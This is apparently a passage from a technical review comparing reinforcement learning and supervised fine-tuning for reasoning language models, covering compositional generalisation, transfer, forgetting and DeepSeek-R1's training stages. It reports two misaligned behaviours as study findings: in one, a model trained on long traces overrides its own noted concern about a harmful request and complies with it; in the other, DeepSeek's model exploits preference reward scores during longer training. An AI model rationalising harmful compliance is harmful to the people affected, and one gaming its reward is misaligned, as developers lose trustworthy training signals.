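RL also needed some earlier exposure to the subject. In another experiment, pre-training included problems of up to 20 operations in one kind of story, but only the simplest, two-operation problems in a second kind. RL then used both kinds equally, so the model had plenty of chances to practise the second. When the second kind had made up 0.1% of pre-training or less, RL failed to carry the model's skills over to it, presumably because, without the basic vocabulary, the model succeeded too rarely to learn.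 When the second kind had made up 1%, which is still about 100 million tokens, RL succeeded even on its 20-operation problems.

These results help explain the disagreement over pass@k. Yue and colleagues tested RL mostly on mathematics and programming, which pre-training covers well, while the studies that found new abilities used tasks that pre-training barely covers. This explanation is reasonable, but the evidence comes from a model with 100 million parameters trained only on arithmetic problems, which is much smaller and more narrowly trained than the models in that dispute.

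### When knowing the parts was not enough

Later tests show that a model can know every part of a task and still learn nothing from RL. Qu (2026, *Primitives and Paths*) followed up the string experiment with two simple operations on five-digit strings. One moves the first digit to the end, and the other adds three to the first digit, with 10 wrapping round to 0. Applied in that order, they turn 72915 into 29157 and then 59157. Qu taught three small models each operation separately, then tested them on sequences of two to four operations.

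The models performed each single operation almost perfectly but solved none of the 150 test sequences in 64 attempts each. Qu gave all of them the same RL training, with or without a little SFT on worked sequences beforehand. The table gives pass@1 before and after RL, in per cent:

| Model | No worked sequences | 100 worked sequences | 300 worked sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0 → 0 | 6.4 → 45.2 | 75.1 → 98.8 |
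| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0 → 0 | 4.6 → 31.1 | 19.2 → 86.8 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 0 → 47.6 | 54.8 → 97.9 | 96.0 → 98.9 |

Gemma learned from RL even though it had solved none of the test problems beforehand. This is consistent with the rule that RL needs successes, because the training logs show that Gemma could already solve 6 of the 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts. Those few successes were enough to start learning.

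SFT on 300 worked sequences, without any RL, raised Qwen3-1.7B's score from zero to 75% and Gemma's to 96%. Good demonstrations can therefore teach composition directly, at least for a task this simple, although RFT failed to do so in the earlier string experiment. When SFT had raised the score only slightly, RL increased both pass@1 and pass@64. After SFT on 100 worked sequences, for example, RL raised Qwen3-1.7B's pass@64 from 18.0% to 48.2%, so it widened the range of problems the model could solve.

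*Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) reports a similar failure with four nested string functions. RL from the start stayed below 3% accuracy, even with twice the token budget. After SFT on compositions had brought the model to about 40%, RL raised it to about 50%. *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training* (Ma and Anand, 2026) found that in program synthesis, SFT taught models to combine operations, while RL preserved the ability but didn't extend it to deeper combinations. The SFT results depended on examples that allowed no shortcuts, and a handful of these were more effective than a set ten times as large that allowed them.

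Other results favour RL. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) trained models on Countdown. The models could then handle more numbers than in training, as well as arrangements of the calculation they had never practised. They learned balanced calculations, which combine two parts of similar size, before long one-sided chains, some of which stayed difficult. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) finds that training on combined tasks improves the single skills, but training on single skills may not be enough for combining them. Likewise, in the first string experiment, RL on single functions barely helped with nested ones.

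### Better use of old methods, or new ones?

Combining known operations is easier than finding a different method. In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) saw no new methods emerge. Their task was arithmetic modulo 11, with arbitrary symbols in place of the numbers. In some problems, the model had to find the result of a series of steps, which is easiest by working forwards. In others, it was given the result and had to find the starting value, which is easiest by working backwards.

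One study fine-tuned copies of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on short problems solved forwards, backwards or both ways, then trained each copy with RL on longer problems. The model trained on both methods soon learned which to use and solved at least 95% of the problems. The forward-only model levelled off at about 60% and the backward-only model at about 50%. Neither improved on the type of problem poorly suited to its method.

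A lack of rewards can't easily explain this. Using forward reasoning, the model solved nearly all the problems suited to that method, so its overall score of 60% implies that it also solved about a fifth of the others. Those successes earned rewards, but the rewards reinforced the awkward method that had produced them. A developer can therefore use the edge of competence to predict when RL will have something to reward, but not whether the model will find a better approach.

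In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) saw new procedures appear. They trained a small model from scratch to rewrite strings by fixed rules, such as replacing "ae" with "c" or "bc" with "a". During RL, the model had to reduce a long string to a single target letter within 256 tokens. On the harder problems, the ordinary solution of applying one rule at a time was too long to fit.

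The model learned to merge rules. For example, it could rewrite "bae" directly as "a", applying both rules above in one step. Its pre-training data contained only single-rule steps, and the group could check each merged step against the rules. The pre-trained model solved none of the 32 hardest test problems in 1,024 attempts, while the RL model could reliably solve such problems within 16 attempts. Merged steps overtook single-rule steps only after about 12,500 training iterations. Krishnamurthy and colleagues trained for at most 1,000 training steps, so a longer run might have ended differently, though the two set-ups are too different for a direct comparison.

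RFT also produced many shortcuts, but most broke the rules. The difference arises because RFT copies every step of a successful attempt, including faulty ones, while GRPO also takes failed attempts into account. Suppose two of eight attempts succeed, and the same faulty step occurs in one success and five failures. With the usual advantages of +1.73 for a success and −0.58 for a failure, the step's total weight is 1.73 − 5 × 0.58 ≈ −1.2, so GRPO makes the step less likely.

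The token limit exaggerates the results, because the pre-trained model might have solved the same problems with ordinary steps if it had been allowed more tokens. RL added a shorter procedure, which can still matter a great deal in practice. Abdulsalam and colleagues report the same effect in Qwen3-4B, a normally pre-trained model. After RL on simplifying logic circuits, it found valid short solutions within 16 attempts that it had rarely found within 1,024 attempts before.

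### From puzzles to mathematics and code

Tests closer to ordinary mathematics have been less encouraging. In *OMEGA* (2025), models learned pairs of mathematical skills by RL and often scored above 69% on each skill, but in almost all cases they failed on problems that needed both. Yuan and colleagues attribute this to training that never rewarded combining the skills, and their own results with single functions support this explanation.

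Sun and colleagues got a better result when they trained a model to write simulations of bouncing balls. The model practised features such as gravity or a moving box separately. After RL, it wrote correct programs for 60% to 70% of problems that combined two features, compared with almost none before. The researchers suggest that a programmer can often combine features by joining pieces of code, while a mathematical problem may need a new line of argument to connect two skills. On simulations that needed a qualitatively different approach, the model's score stayed near zero, as it did on most such problems in *OMEGA*.

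The conditions for success are also harder to check on real problems. Nobody has a complete list of the skills that an olympiad problem requires, and even in Qu's simple task, testing each skill separately could lead a developer to conclude wrongly that a model lacked one. Models that had seen the adding operation only inside longer sequences used it correctly there but almost always failed when asked to perform it alone.

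The artificial tasks therefore show that RL can widen the range of problems a model can solve, and what helps it do so, but not how often this happens in ordinary training. A large base model has probably seen plenty of school mathematics and code in common programming languages, so it may have little left to gain there at high k. RL seems more likely to add something in an unfamiliar programming language, or on problems somewhat longer than those the model has seen. Programming also has the advantage that test cases make partial credit easy to give, while grading the intermediate steps of a mathematical argument takes much more work.

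### Is a combination a new skill?

Yuan and colleagues count a combination as a new skill if it lets a model solve problems it couldn't solve before. This matches everyday usage, since we wouldn't say that a child who can multiply and subtract can already do long division. But almost any solution combines things the model already knows, if only words, so the definition needs a limit. A sensible one is to require success on unfamiliar functions and at greater depths, where a model that had merely memorised certain pairs would fail.

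The string model passed that test, but RL may have restored a general habit that the first stage of training had suppressed, rather than taught a new skill. Before the experiment, Llama-3.1-8B had been trained on a great deal of code, which surely included nested functions. The first stage then trained it on about 116,000 examples that each used a single function, and afterwards it ignored the nesting in more than half of its answers to three-function problems. A restored habit would also explain why training on strings helped with Countdown. Testing the model on nested problems with the definitions included, before and after the first stage, would help distinguish the two explanations.

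This objection applies less to the model trained only on rewriting rules, because its pre-training contained no merged steps that a later stage could have suppressed. A series of old steps could do the same work as each new one, but long division can also be broken into simpler steps, and learning it still counts as learning a new skill.

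## Does reinforcement learning generalise better than imitation?

Most of the comparisons so far tested models on the kind of problem they were trained on. But training on one kind of task also changes how well a model does others. A model trained only on mathematics may get better at physics questions, because working in careful steps helps there too. It may also get worse at following instructions it could follow before, such as "answer in exactly three sentences". These effects are usually called transfer and forgetting.

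Claims that RL "generalises" often don't separate keeping old skills from learning new ones, since a score outside the training field shows only the net change. The starting model also matters, because a finished assistant has more skills to lose than a base model. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (Ren, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that many comparisons of SFT and RL measure how much of its old ability a model retains, and give little information about what it has newly learned to do.

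### A card game with new rules

The slogan "SFT memorizes, RL generalizes" comes from the title of a paper by Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025), who trained an 11B Llama model that reads both text and images on two tasks. In a card game, the model had to combine the values of four cards with basic arithmetic to make 24. The jack, queen and king all counted as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In a navigation task, the model had to follow a route through city streets. Training used compass directions such as "north", and the test used relative ones such as "left".

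Suppose the cards are a king, a seven, a three and an ace. Under the training rules, the king counts as 10, and one solution is 10 + 7 × (3 − 1) = 24. Under the test rules, it counts as 13, and one solution is 13 + 7 + 3 + 1 = 24. A model that has learned to treat every king as 10 will give the old answer even when the prompt states the new rule.

Both methods started from a model that had already had a little SFT, because without it the model followed the required format too poorly for RL to work. These are the scores under the new rules, in per cent:

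| Test | Starting model | More SFT | RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card game, text | 11.5 | 3.4 | 15.0 |
| Card game, images | 11.2 | 5.6 | 14.2 |
| Navigation, text | 80.8 | 1.3 | 91.8 |
| Navigation, images | 35.7 | 2.5 | 45.0 |

RL raised every score, by 3 to 11 points. Most of the gap between the methods comes from the drop in scores under SFT, which made the model forget what it could already do. The starting model could navigate by "left" and "right" four times out of five, and further SFT on compass directions almost completely removed that ability.

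The training examples made this likely. They contained no long reasoning traces, as Ren and colleagues note, so the student saw answers without any discussion of the rules. The rules also never changed during training, and a student can predict the next token well without reading an instruction that is always the same. In *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025) varied the instructions during SFT on the same card game. Their student then adapted to rules it hadn't seen, and worked reasoning in the examples helped it with harder puzzles. Yu and colleagues list varied prompts as a standard way to stop a student from relying on surface wording. The collapse in the table is therefore better evidence about SFT on uniform short answers than about imitation in general.

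### From mathematics to other subjects

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) asked the same question about ordinary reasoning models in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* They tested more than 20 open models on mathematics, on other reasoning tasks such as science, programming and planning, and on tasks that need little reasoning, such as following instructions. Most models that improved in mathematics gained much less elsewhere, and some got worse. Models trained with RL tended to transfer better than models trained with SFT.

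Those models also differed in data, size and starting point, so the group trained Qwen3-14B on mathematics alone, once with RL and once with SFT on solutions by the larger Qwen3-32B. The RL model improved in other fields too, while the SFT model gained in mathematics but lost some of its general abilities. RL also changed the model's internal activations and choice of tokens much less than SFT did.

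Ren and colleagues repeated the SFT half of this experiment with longer training. They used 20,480 mathematical traces from Qwen3-32B, all with correct answers, and trained on them for eight epochs. The table gives averages over three runs of Qwen3-14B-Base. IFEval is a set of 541 instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit.

| Training steps | AIME 2024 | LiveCodeBench | GPQA Diamond | IFEval | Tokens per GPQA answer |
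|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14.7 | 37.5 | 41.8 | 64.2 | 1,000 |
| 20 | 24.3 | 15.5 | 29.3 | 35.6 | 23,300 |
| 80 (one pass) | 48.3 | 42.0 | 46.1 | 58.2 | 17,000 |
| 640 (eight passes) | 66.0 | 54.5 | 63.4 | 68.4 | 9,000 |

After one pass, the results resemble those Huan and colleagues reported, with a large gain in mathematics, small gains in science and programming, and a loss in following instructions. After eight passes, every score is above its starting value. The weaker results after one pass were therefore partly due to too little training, and stopping there would have led a researcher to blame SFT alone.

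Scores may fall before they rise because the student copies the length of the traces before it learns to finish them. After 20 steps, it wrote 23 times as many tokens per science question as before (last column), so many answers were probably cut off at the 32,768-token limit. Ren and colleagues found the same dip and recovery with R1 as the teacher and with traces about programming. The dip also appeared when they kept the learning rate constant, so the usual gradual reduction doesn't explain it. Too much training can also lower scores. With twice the learning rate, no reduction and 16 passes, scores fell again in most fields, including mathematics.

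### Skills that did not come back

Models gained new skills more reliably than they recovered old ones. IBM's Granite-4.1-8B-Base, trained on the same traces, rose from 7.8% to 43.8% on LiveCodeBench and from 31.6% to 50.2% on GPQA Diamond. Its IFEval score fell from 55.2% to 26.5% in the first 20 steps and had recovered only to 42.3% by the end. The run produced both strong transfer and lasting forgetting, and averaging the scores would have hidden the forgetting.

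Training on long traces also made Qwen3-14B-Base more likely to comply with harmful requests. On a set of 300 such requests, it complied fully with 20.0% before training and 53.7% after. When Ren and colleagues trained it on only the final worked solutions, the figure was 23.3%. The model trained on long traces often wrote in its reasoning that a request was dangerous, then concluded that answering could serve an educational purpose and complied. The group suspects that the model had learned to persist through obstacles, including its own reluctance. They didn't measure refusals after RL, so the result doesn't show whether RL avoids this problem.

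### Which traces, and for which student?

The same study compares several kinds of training data. These are Qwen3-14B-Base's scores after eight passes over about 20,000 examples of each kind. MMLU-Pro is a large set of multiple-choice questions on many subjects, with up to ten options each.

| Training data | MATH-500 | LiveCodeBench | MMLU-Pro | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.8 | 37.5 | 61.8 | 64.2 |
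| Long traces and solutions | 95.1 | 55.1 | 74.4 | 68.9 |
| The same solutions without the traces | 82.4 | 40.3 | 69.1 | 71.7 |
| Solutions written by people | 74.8 | 20.4 | 59.0 | 52.8 |
| Long traces on Countdown puzzles | 91.5 | 43.8 | 65.4 | 61.3 |

The human solutions answer the same questions as the first two sets, but many are terse or skip steps, and training on them lowered the model's score on all four tests. Several earlier studies of how SFT generalises had used this kind of data. Training on Countdown traces raised the MATH-500 score by almost 14 points and the programming score by 6, even though the traces contain no mathematics beyond basic arithmetic. The model probably learned habits that transfer to other problems, such as trying a combination, noticing that it fails and going back. This agrees with the experiments in which training on traces full of wrong answers still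 improved a student.

A weak student gets much less from good traces. After the same training on long mathematical traces, Qwen3-1.7B-Base fell from 58.9% to 56.2% on MATH-500 and from 14.3% to 9.4% on GPQA Diamond. It wrote about 16,800 tokens per MATH-500 problem, three times as many as the 14B student. On one problem it found the right candidates early, then rechecked the same three numbers dozens of times until it reached the token limit. Size isn't the whole explanation, because InternLM2.5-20B, which is larger than Qwen3-14B but knew less mathematics at the start, gained less than a point on MATH-500 from the Countdown traces.

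### A ratio that favours small gains

Ren and colleagues also trained Qwen3-14B-Base with GRPO, using the same questions and number of updates. RL transferred too, raising the GPQA Diamond score from 41.8% to 51.2% and the LiveCodeBench score from 37.5% to 44.0%. But SFT on long traces did better on all five reasoning tests, scoring 63.3% on GPQA Diamond and 55.1% on LiveCodeBench.

The comparison isn't a fair contest. The RL run raised the AIME 2024 score by only 5 points, far less than good RL recipes achieve, and the group didn't match the compute. It does show how much depends on the measure, though. Huan and colleagues use an index that divides a model's relative improvement in other fields by its relative improvement in mathematics. With AIME standing for mathematics and GPQA Diamond for the other fields, the calculation for these two models is:

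| | Relative gain on AIME | Relative gain on GPQA | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on long traces | 349% | 51% | 15% |
| GRPO | 34% | 22% | 66% |

RL generalises more than four times as well by this index, although the SFT model scores 12 points higher on science. A ratio helps test whether a model has learned something specific to mathematics, but it's a poor guide to which method gives the better model, because a run can get a higher ratio by learning less mathematics.

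### One answer per question, or eight?

In most comparisons, RL also gets more text to learn from. A typical run samples eight attempts at every question, while the SFT student is trained on one correct solution. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) removed this difference in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on about 17,000 mathematics problems and tested it on twelve question sets from other fields, including science, planning and Chinese school subjects. RL raised the average score from 33.8% to 43.8%.

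For SFT they collected answers to the same problems from two models, the stronger Qwen3-14B and the model they had just trained with RL. At first they kept one correct answer per question. Then they counted how many correct and wrong attempts RL had seen on each question and gave SFT the same number of each, 138,264 in all. The table shows the averages over the twelve tests:

| Source of the SFT data | One correct answer per question | As many answers as RL saw |
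|---|---|---|
| RL-trained model | 38.7 | 43.7 |
| 90% RL-trained model, 10% Qwen3-14B | 38.7 | 44.4 |
| 50% each | 35.4 | 42.9 |
| 10% RL-trained model, 90% Qwen3-14B | 36.7 | 41.3 |
| Qwen3-14B | 34.9 | 36.7 |

With equal amounts of data, SFT on the RL-trained model's answers matched RL. The 90/10 mixture scored 0.6 points higher, but this is about one standard error and the group trained each model only once, so it is safer to call this a tie. When the group repeated the experiment with Qwen3-8B-Base, the best mixture scored 42.6% and RL scored 42.5%.

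The matched answers included 98,641 wrong ones. Adding the correct answers had already brought SFT close to RL, and adding the wrong ones helped a little more. Two other models judged samples of the wrong answers and rated the intermediate steps entirely or mostly correct in 91% and 82% of cases. Replacing about 10,000 wrong answers with additional correct ones didn't improve the average, which was then 43.4%.

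This result is weaker evidence for imitation than it seems, because the best data came from a model that had already been through RL on the same questions. A developer would have to run RL before SFT could match it. When the teacher was the stronger Qwen3-14B, the kind a developer would normally choose, the student scored seven points lower. In the similar experiment by Kim and colleagues, SFT could also reproduce the gains from RL only after RL had been run.

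### More passes or more examples?

SFT on eight times as many answers also involves more training, so Hou and colleagues ran tests that held the amount of training roughly fixed. Three passes over the 39,623 correct answers did worse than one pass over the full set, and so did repeated passes over smaller random samples. The researchers conclude that the number of different answers matters more than the amount of compute.

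Ren and colleagues found the opposite for long traces. With the number of updates fixed, eight passes over 2,500 examples gave 59.9% on GPQA Diamond, while one pass over 20,000 gave 46.8%. Eight passes over all 20,000, with larger batches, scored higher than either, so variety helped once the student had seen each trace often enough.

The difference probably comes from how much the training text differs from what the student would write itself. Long traces by a strong reasoning model are hard to learn, and after one pass over them the student still writes at great length without finishing. Answers by an RL-trained copy of the student are close to what it would write anyway. If so, Qwen3-14B did poorly as a teacher partly because Hou and colleagues went through each of their main SFT datasets only once.

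They attribute the value of more answers to the variety of methods in them. Another model labelled the methods in each solution and found 138 kinds, from modular arithmetic to proof by contradiction. A method counted as covered if it appeared at least 100 times. One answer per question from the RL-trained model covered 101 of the 138, and eight answers covered 132. When the group filtered out the rare methods before training, the student used those methods less on MMLU-Pro, in 40 correct answers instead of 108. These counts don't show how much the overall score fell.

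The experiments come with a proof that, in a very simple network, SFT fails on methods that are rare in its data, while RL learns all correct methods equally well. The SFT result is plausible, but the RL result doesn't match most real runs, which tend to narrow the range of answers a model gives. RL learns nothing from questions on which every attempt fails. Leaving those questions out of the SFT data improved general reasoning even though it made the dataset smaller, so some of RL's advantage may come from skipping them automatically.

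### Two tests that decide the average

The individual test results call for some caution about the whole comparison. About four-fifths of the improvement from RL comes from three of the twelve tests, one of which is MMLU-Pro. Its questions have ten options, so guessing would score about 10%. The untrained model scored 9.2%, although Ren and colleagues measured the same model at 34.8%. The student trained on one answer per question from Qwen3-14B scored 1.1%. A score so far below guessing almost certainly means that the marking program found no usable answer, because the model put it in the wrong form or ran out of tokens.

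The same student scored 0.8% on MMLU-Pro+, a test built from MMLU-Pro. Leaving out both tests changes the averages considerably:

| Training of Qwen2.5-7B | All twelve tests | Without the two |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33.8 | 37.5 |
| SFT, one answer per question, Qwen3-14B | 34.9 | 41.7 |
| SFT, one answer per question, RL-trained model | 38.7 | 43.2 |
| SFT, one answer per question, 70/30 mixture | 40.1 | 44.5 |
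| RL | 43.8 | 44.7 |

RL's lead over the student of Qwen3-14B shrinks from 8.9 points to 3.0, and its lead over the mixture, which takes 70% of its answers from the RL-trained model, nearly disappears. So even with one answer per question, most of the gap came from two tests on which the students apparently failed to give a readable answer. That failure would matter to a user, but it's a different problem from being unable to reason outside mathematics.

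### Forgetting and distance

The evidence favours RL more strongly on how much a model forgets. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, science questions and the use of software tools, then tested it on unrelated skills it already had. They ran both RL and imitation with many settings and compared models that had learned the new task equally well. This matters because a model can forget very little simply by learning very little. In these comparisons, the models trained with RL kept more of their old skills.

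They found that forgetting depended on how far training had moved the model from its starting point, regardless of the training method. They measured this distance as the KL divergence between the trained model and the starting model on prompts from the new task. A developer can therefore estimate the forgetting without testing the old skills.

RL tends to travel a short distance because many tasks have more than one correct answer. To study this, the group used a small network that looks at a handwritten digit and may give any digit of the same parity, so that every even number is a correct answer to a picture of a 6. Suppose the network starts with these probabilities:

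| | "0" | "4" | Odd digits | KL(trained‖start) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting network | 45% | 15% | 40% | 0 |
| Closest solution | 75% | 25% | 0% | 0.51 |
| Trained on the label "4" | 0% | 100% | 0% | 1.90 |

Both trained networks are always right, but the one that learned the label "4" had to move almost four times as far. In general, if the starting model is right with probability p, then for any model π that is always right,

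$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \log\frac{1}{p} + D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0(\cdot \mid \text{correct})\big)$$

where π₀ is the starting model and π₀(· | correct) is the starting model restricted to its correct answers. The last term is never negative, so the closest solution keeps the starting model's own proportions among the correct answers. In the example, log(1/0.6) ≈ 0.51. RL moves towards such a solution, because it samples the model's own answers and strengthens those that are right. SFT moves towards whatever labels or traces its data contains, however far away they are.

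Shenfeld and colleagues then tested whether imitation itself causes forgetting. For the small network, they could calculate the closest solution exactly, and they used it to generate data for SFT. A network trained on this ideal data forgot even less than one trained with RL. The reward therefore helps by leading the model to a nearby solution that nobody has to work out in advance, not by protecting old skills directly.

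In another comparison, forgetting depended on whether the model kept writing its own attempts during training, not on whether it was penalised for wrong answers. A simple form of RL that learned only from the model's correct attempts caused about as little forgetting as GRPO. A method that used fixed examples but also learned from wrong answers caused about as much as SFT.

The link between distance and forgetting was weaker in the language models than in the small network, and results from a 3B model are limited evidence for a general law. The ideal data also can't be obtained for real reasoning tasks. The closest practical substitute is to sample answers from the starting model and keep the correct ones, but when Kim and colleagues did this, their model hardly improved.

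### Fresh text and stale text

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion in *Retaining by Doing* after training Llama and Qwen models on instruction following, general knowledge and arithmetic. Models trained with RL forgot less than those trained with SFT, and learned the new task as well or better. To find out why, the researchers varied parts of the RL algorithm. Neither the penalty for drifting from the starting model nor the method of calculating advantages explained the difference, so by elimination they attributed it to RL's use of text the model generates itself.

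The forward KL in SFT favours covering everything in the target, but the target contains only the new task, so this doesn't protect old behaviour. Chen and colleagues picture the model's probability as two humps, one for old behaviour and one for the new task. Forward KL penalises the model heavily wherever the target has probability and the model has almost none, so training takes probability from the old hump to fill the gap. Reverse KL is measured only on what the model itself writes, and training can move the new hump into place without moving the old one.

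They also found that having the model write new examples at the start of each pass through the data, instead of at every step, was enough to reduce forgetting considerably and took much less compute.

An experiment by Thinking Machines Lab shows what happens when the text is never renewed. The company sampled answers from Qwen3-32B and fine-tuned the same model on them. On average this should change nothing. If y is a sample from π_θ, then

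$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y)] = \sum_y \nabla_\theta\, \pi_\theta(y) = \nabla_\theta\, 1 = 0$$

because the probabilities always add up to 1. Yet the model's IFEval score fell at every practical learning rate. The company's explanation is that each batch differs by chance from the model's true distribution. The first update moves the model slightly, and from then on the stored answers are no longer quite its own, so later updates can carry it further away.

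Training on a model's own text therefore protects it from forgetting only while that text comes from the model's current version. The size of the updates also matters. Hou and colleagues used a learning rate ten times higher for SFT than for RL, as is common. Some of the forgetting that people attribute to imitation may come from these larger updates. Shenfeld and colleagues avoided much of this problem by trying many settings for each method.

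### Learning company documents

RL can't be used to avoid forgetting when the new material is facts the model has never seen, because the model's own attempts won't contain those facts. Thinking Machines Lab faced this problem when it trained Qwen3-8B, which had already been trained as an assistant, to answer questions about the company's internal documents.

| Model | Questions about the documents | IFEval |
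|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 18% | 85% |
| After SFT on documents alone | 43% | 45% |
| After SFT on 70% documents, 30% chat | 36% | 79% |
| The same mixture, then on-policy distillation | 41% | 83% |

SFT on the documents alone taught the most facts but almost halved the IFEval score. Mixing in ordinary conversations, with answers written by Qwen3-8B itself, made the drop smaller. Answers from the larger Qwen3-32B preserved the old behaviour less well, which again suggests that training on text close to the model's own causes less forgetting. No mixture kept the original score. Training only a small set of added parameters also lowered the score, and it taught the model fewer facts.

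The company then repaired the model with on-policy distillation, using the original Qwen3-8B as the teacher and general chat prompts unrelated to the documents. Its IFEval score recovered to within two points of the starting value. The model also answered more questions about the documents correctly than before the repair, probably because it had become better at answering questions in general. The repair moved the student back towards its old behaviour by training it to match a fixed teacher on text the student had just generated, without using a reward.

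### Reward, own text or data?

Transfer and forgetting have different explanations in these experiments. Forgetting depends mostly on how far training moves the model from its starting point, and training on text that the current model generates keeps that movement small. Changes to SFT that also limit the movement should therefore reduce forgetting. Yu and colleagues describe several, including a KL penalty for drifting from the starting model and having the student rewrite a teacher's solutions in its own way before training on them.

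A model can transfer what it learns to other subjects without a reward or text it wrote itself. In experiments by Ren and colleagues, the 14B student gained 22 points on graduate-level science questions after training only on another model's mathematics traces. It needed good long traces, enough passes over them and enough ability to use them. The amount and variety of the data also matter, but their effect depends on which model wrote the data. In experiments by Hou and colleagues, matching the number of answers used for imitation to the number used in RL added 5 points when the RL-trained model had written them and less than 2 when Qwen3-14B had.

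In both cases, the reward helps indirectly. It selects correct solutions from those the model already tends to write, which produces useful data that is close to what the model would write itself. SFT on such data can do about as well as RL.

The choice of training method depends on what the model can already do. A base model that has to learn to reason has comparatively little to lose, so a long run of SFT on a strong teacher's traces is reasonable, provided the developer doesn't stop during the dip. The same training can damage a finished assistant's instruction following and refusals, so RL or on-policy distillation is the safer way to add a skill to one. If SFT is unavoidable, the developer needs to test the old skills separately from the new one.

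## What is gained by using both?

Most developers train a model on reasoning traces first and then apply RL, because RL can only reinforce correct attempts that the model already makes. With GRPO, a model learns almost nothing from a problem that it solves once in 1,000 attempts. If training on traces raises the success rate to 10%, 57% of groups of eight rollouts contain both successes and failures, and RL can raise the rate much further.

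RL also reduces exposure bias, because the student trains on text it generates itself. Distillation followed by RL beat either method alone in experiments by Mistral and by Javaheri and colleagues.

### DeepSeek's four stages

DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained with RL alone, reasoned well but was awkward to use. It mixed English and Chinese in the same trace, its reasoning was hard to read, and it was weak at writing and general questions. DeepSeek went back to the base model and trained R1 in four stages meant to repair these faults:

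1. SFT on a few thousand traces in a conversational style, to make the reasoning readable.
2. RL on reasoning problems, with an added reward for the share of words in the trace that belong to the intended language. DeepSeek found that this reward slightly lowered performance, but kept it because people prefer the result.
3. SFT on the 800,000 filtered examples, which include writing and other general tasks.
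4. RL with checked answers for reasoning, and neural networks that score general answers for helpfulness and harmlessness. DeepSeek used the preference scores only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps, because the model learned to exploit them if training went on longer.

*DeepSeek-R1* gives scores after every stage. In the table below, AlpacaEval measures how often a judge prefers the model's answers to a reference model's, and SimpleQA consists of short factual questions.

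| Test | R1-Zero | After stage 1 | After stage 2 | After stage 3 | After stage 4 (R1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| GPQA Diamond | 75.8 | 66.1 | 70.7 | 71.2 | 71.5 |
| LiveCodeBench | 50.0 | 57.5 | 63.5 | 64.6 | 65.9 |
| IFEval | 46.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 | 78.1 | 83.3 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | 24.7 | 50.1 | 55.8 | 62.1 | 87.6 |
| SimpleQA | 30.3 | 17.8 | 28.2 | 24.9 | 30.1 |

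In stage 1, training on a few thousand traces raised the AIME score from the base model's 15.6% most of the way to R1-Zero's. DeepSeek describes the remaining gap as a partial loss of reasoning ability, but the model hadn't yet been through any RL. The first round of RL then added 15 points on AIME and almost nothing on IFEval, while the last round added 25 points on AlpacaEval and less than two on AIME.

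The finished R1 scores only slightly higher than R1-Zero on AIME and lower on GPQA Diamond. On a Chinese mathematics olympiad it scored 78.8%, nearly ten points below R1-Zero. The traces mainly made R1 a better assistant and programmer, so its training is weak evidence that traces also help a very large model reason. A small model has more to gain from them because it rarely solves hard problems by itself.

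### RL on distilled students

DeepSeek applied no RL to its six distilled students, but other groups soon did. Luo, Tan and colleagues made DeepScaleR by applying RL to R1's 1.5B student on about 40,000 competition problems. They estimated that repeating DeepSeek's RL procedure would take at least 70,000 GPU-hours even for a model this small. They used only 3,800 GPU-hours, worth about $4,500, because they started from a distilled model and kept its rollouts short at first. They raised the length limit to 16,000 tokens at step 1,040 and to 24,000 at step 1,520.

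Nvidia used a similar schedule for larger students. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *AceReason-Nemotron*, started from R1's 7B and 14B students. A month later Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1*, applied the same RL recipe to a 7B student that they had distilled from R1 themselves, with more and better data. These are the developers' own scores before and after RL:

| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench v5 |
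|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR, 1.5B | 28.8 → 43.1 | – | – |
| AceReason 1.0, 7B | 55.5 → 69.0 | 39.0 → 53.6 | 37.6 → 51.8 |
| AceReason 1.0, 14B | 69.7 → 78.6 | 50.2 → 67.4 | 53.1 → 61.1 |
| AceReason 1.1, 7B | 62.0 → 72.6 | 48.4 → 64.8 | 48.8 → 57.2 |

Nvidia ran RL on mathematics and programming separately because checking 1,024 answers took about 4 seconds in mathematics but more than 9 minutes in programming, where the checker has to run each solution against its test cases. RL on mathematics alone also raised the 7B model's programming score from 37.6% to 44.4%. By contrast, a 14B student trained only on mathematical traces scored 76.3% on AIME 2024 but 19.3% on the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench, far below R1's general 14B student.

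In the first phase, with a limit of 8,000 tokens, the 7B model's AIME score fell and then took 1,000 to 2,000 steps to recover. When Nvidia doubled the limit, the score rose from 55% to 62% within 500 steps. Runs that skipped the first phase ended with lower scores. Nvidia's explanation is that the model first learns to compress its reasoning, which leaves it more room to use later.

Nvidia also used the teacher, R1, to filter problems for the RL stage. It kept a mathematics problem only if R1's most common answer in up to eight attempts matched the reference answer, because the problems R1 never solved were often garbled. The choice of problems affected the results. In one phase, training on the 2,200 hardest problems gave a higher AIME score than training on all 49,000.

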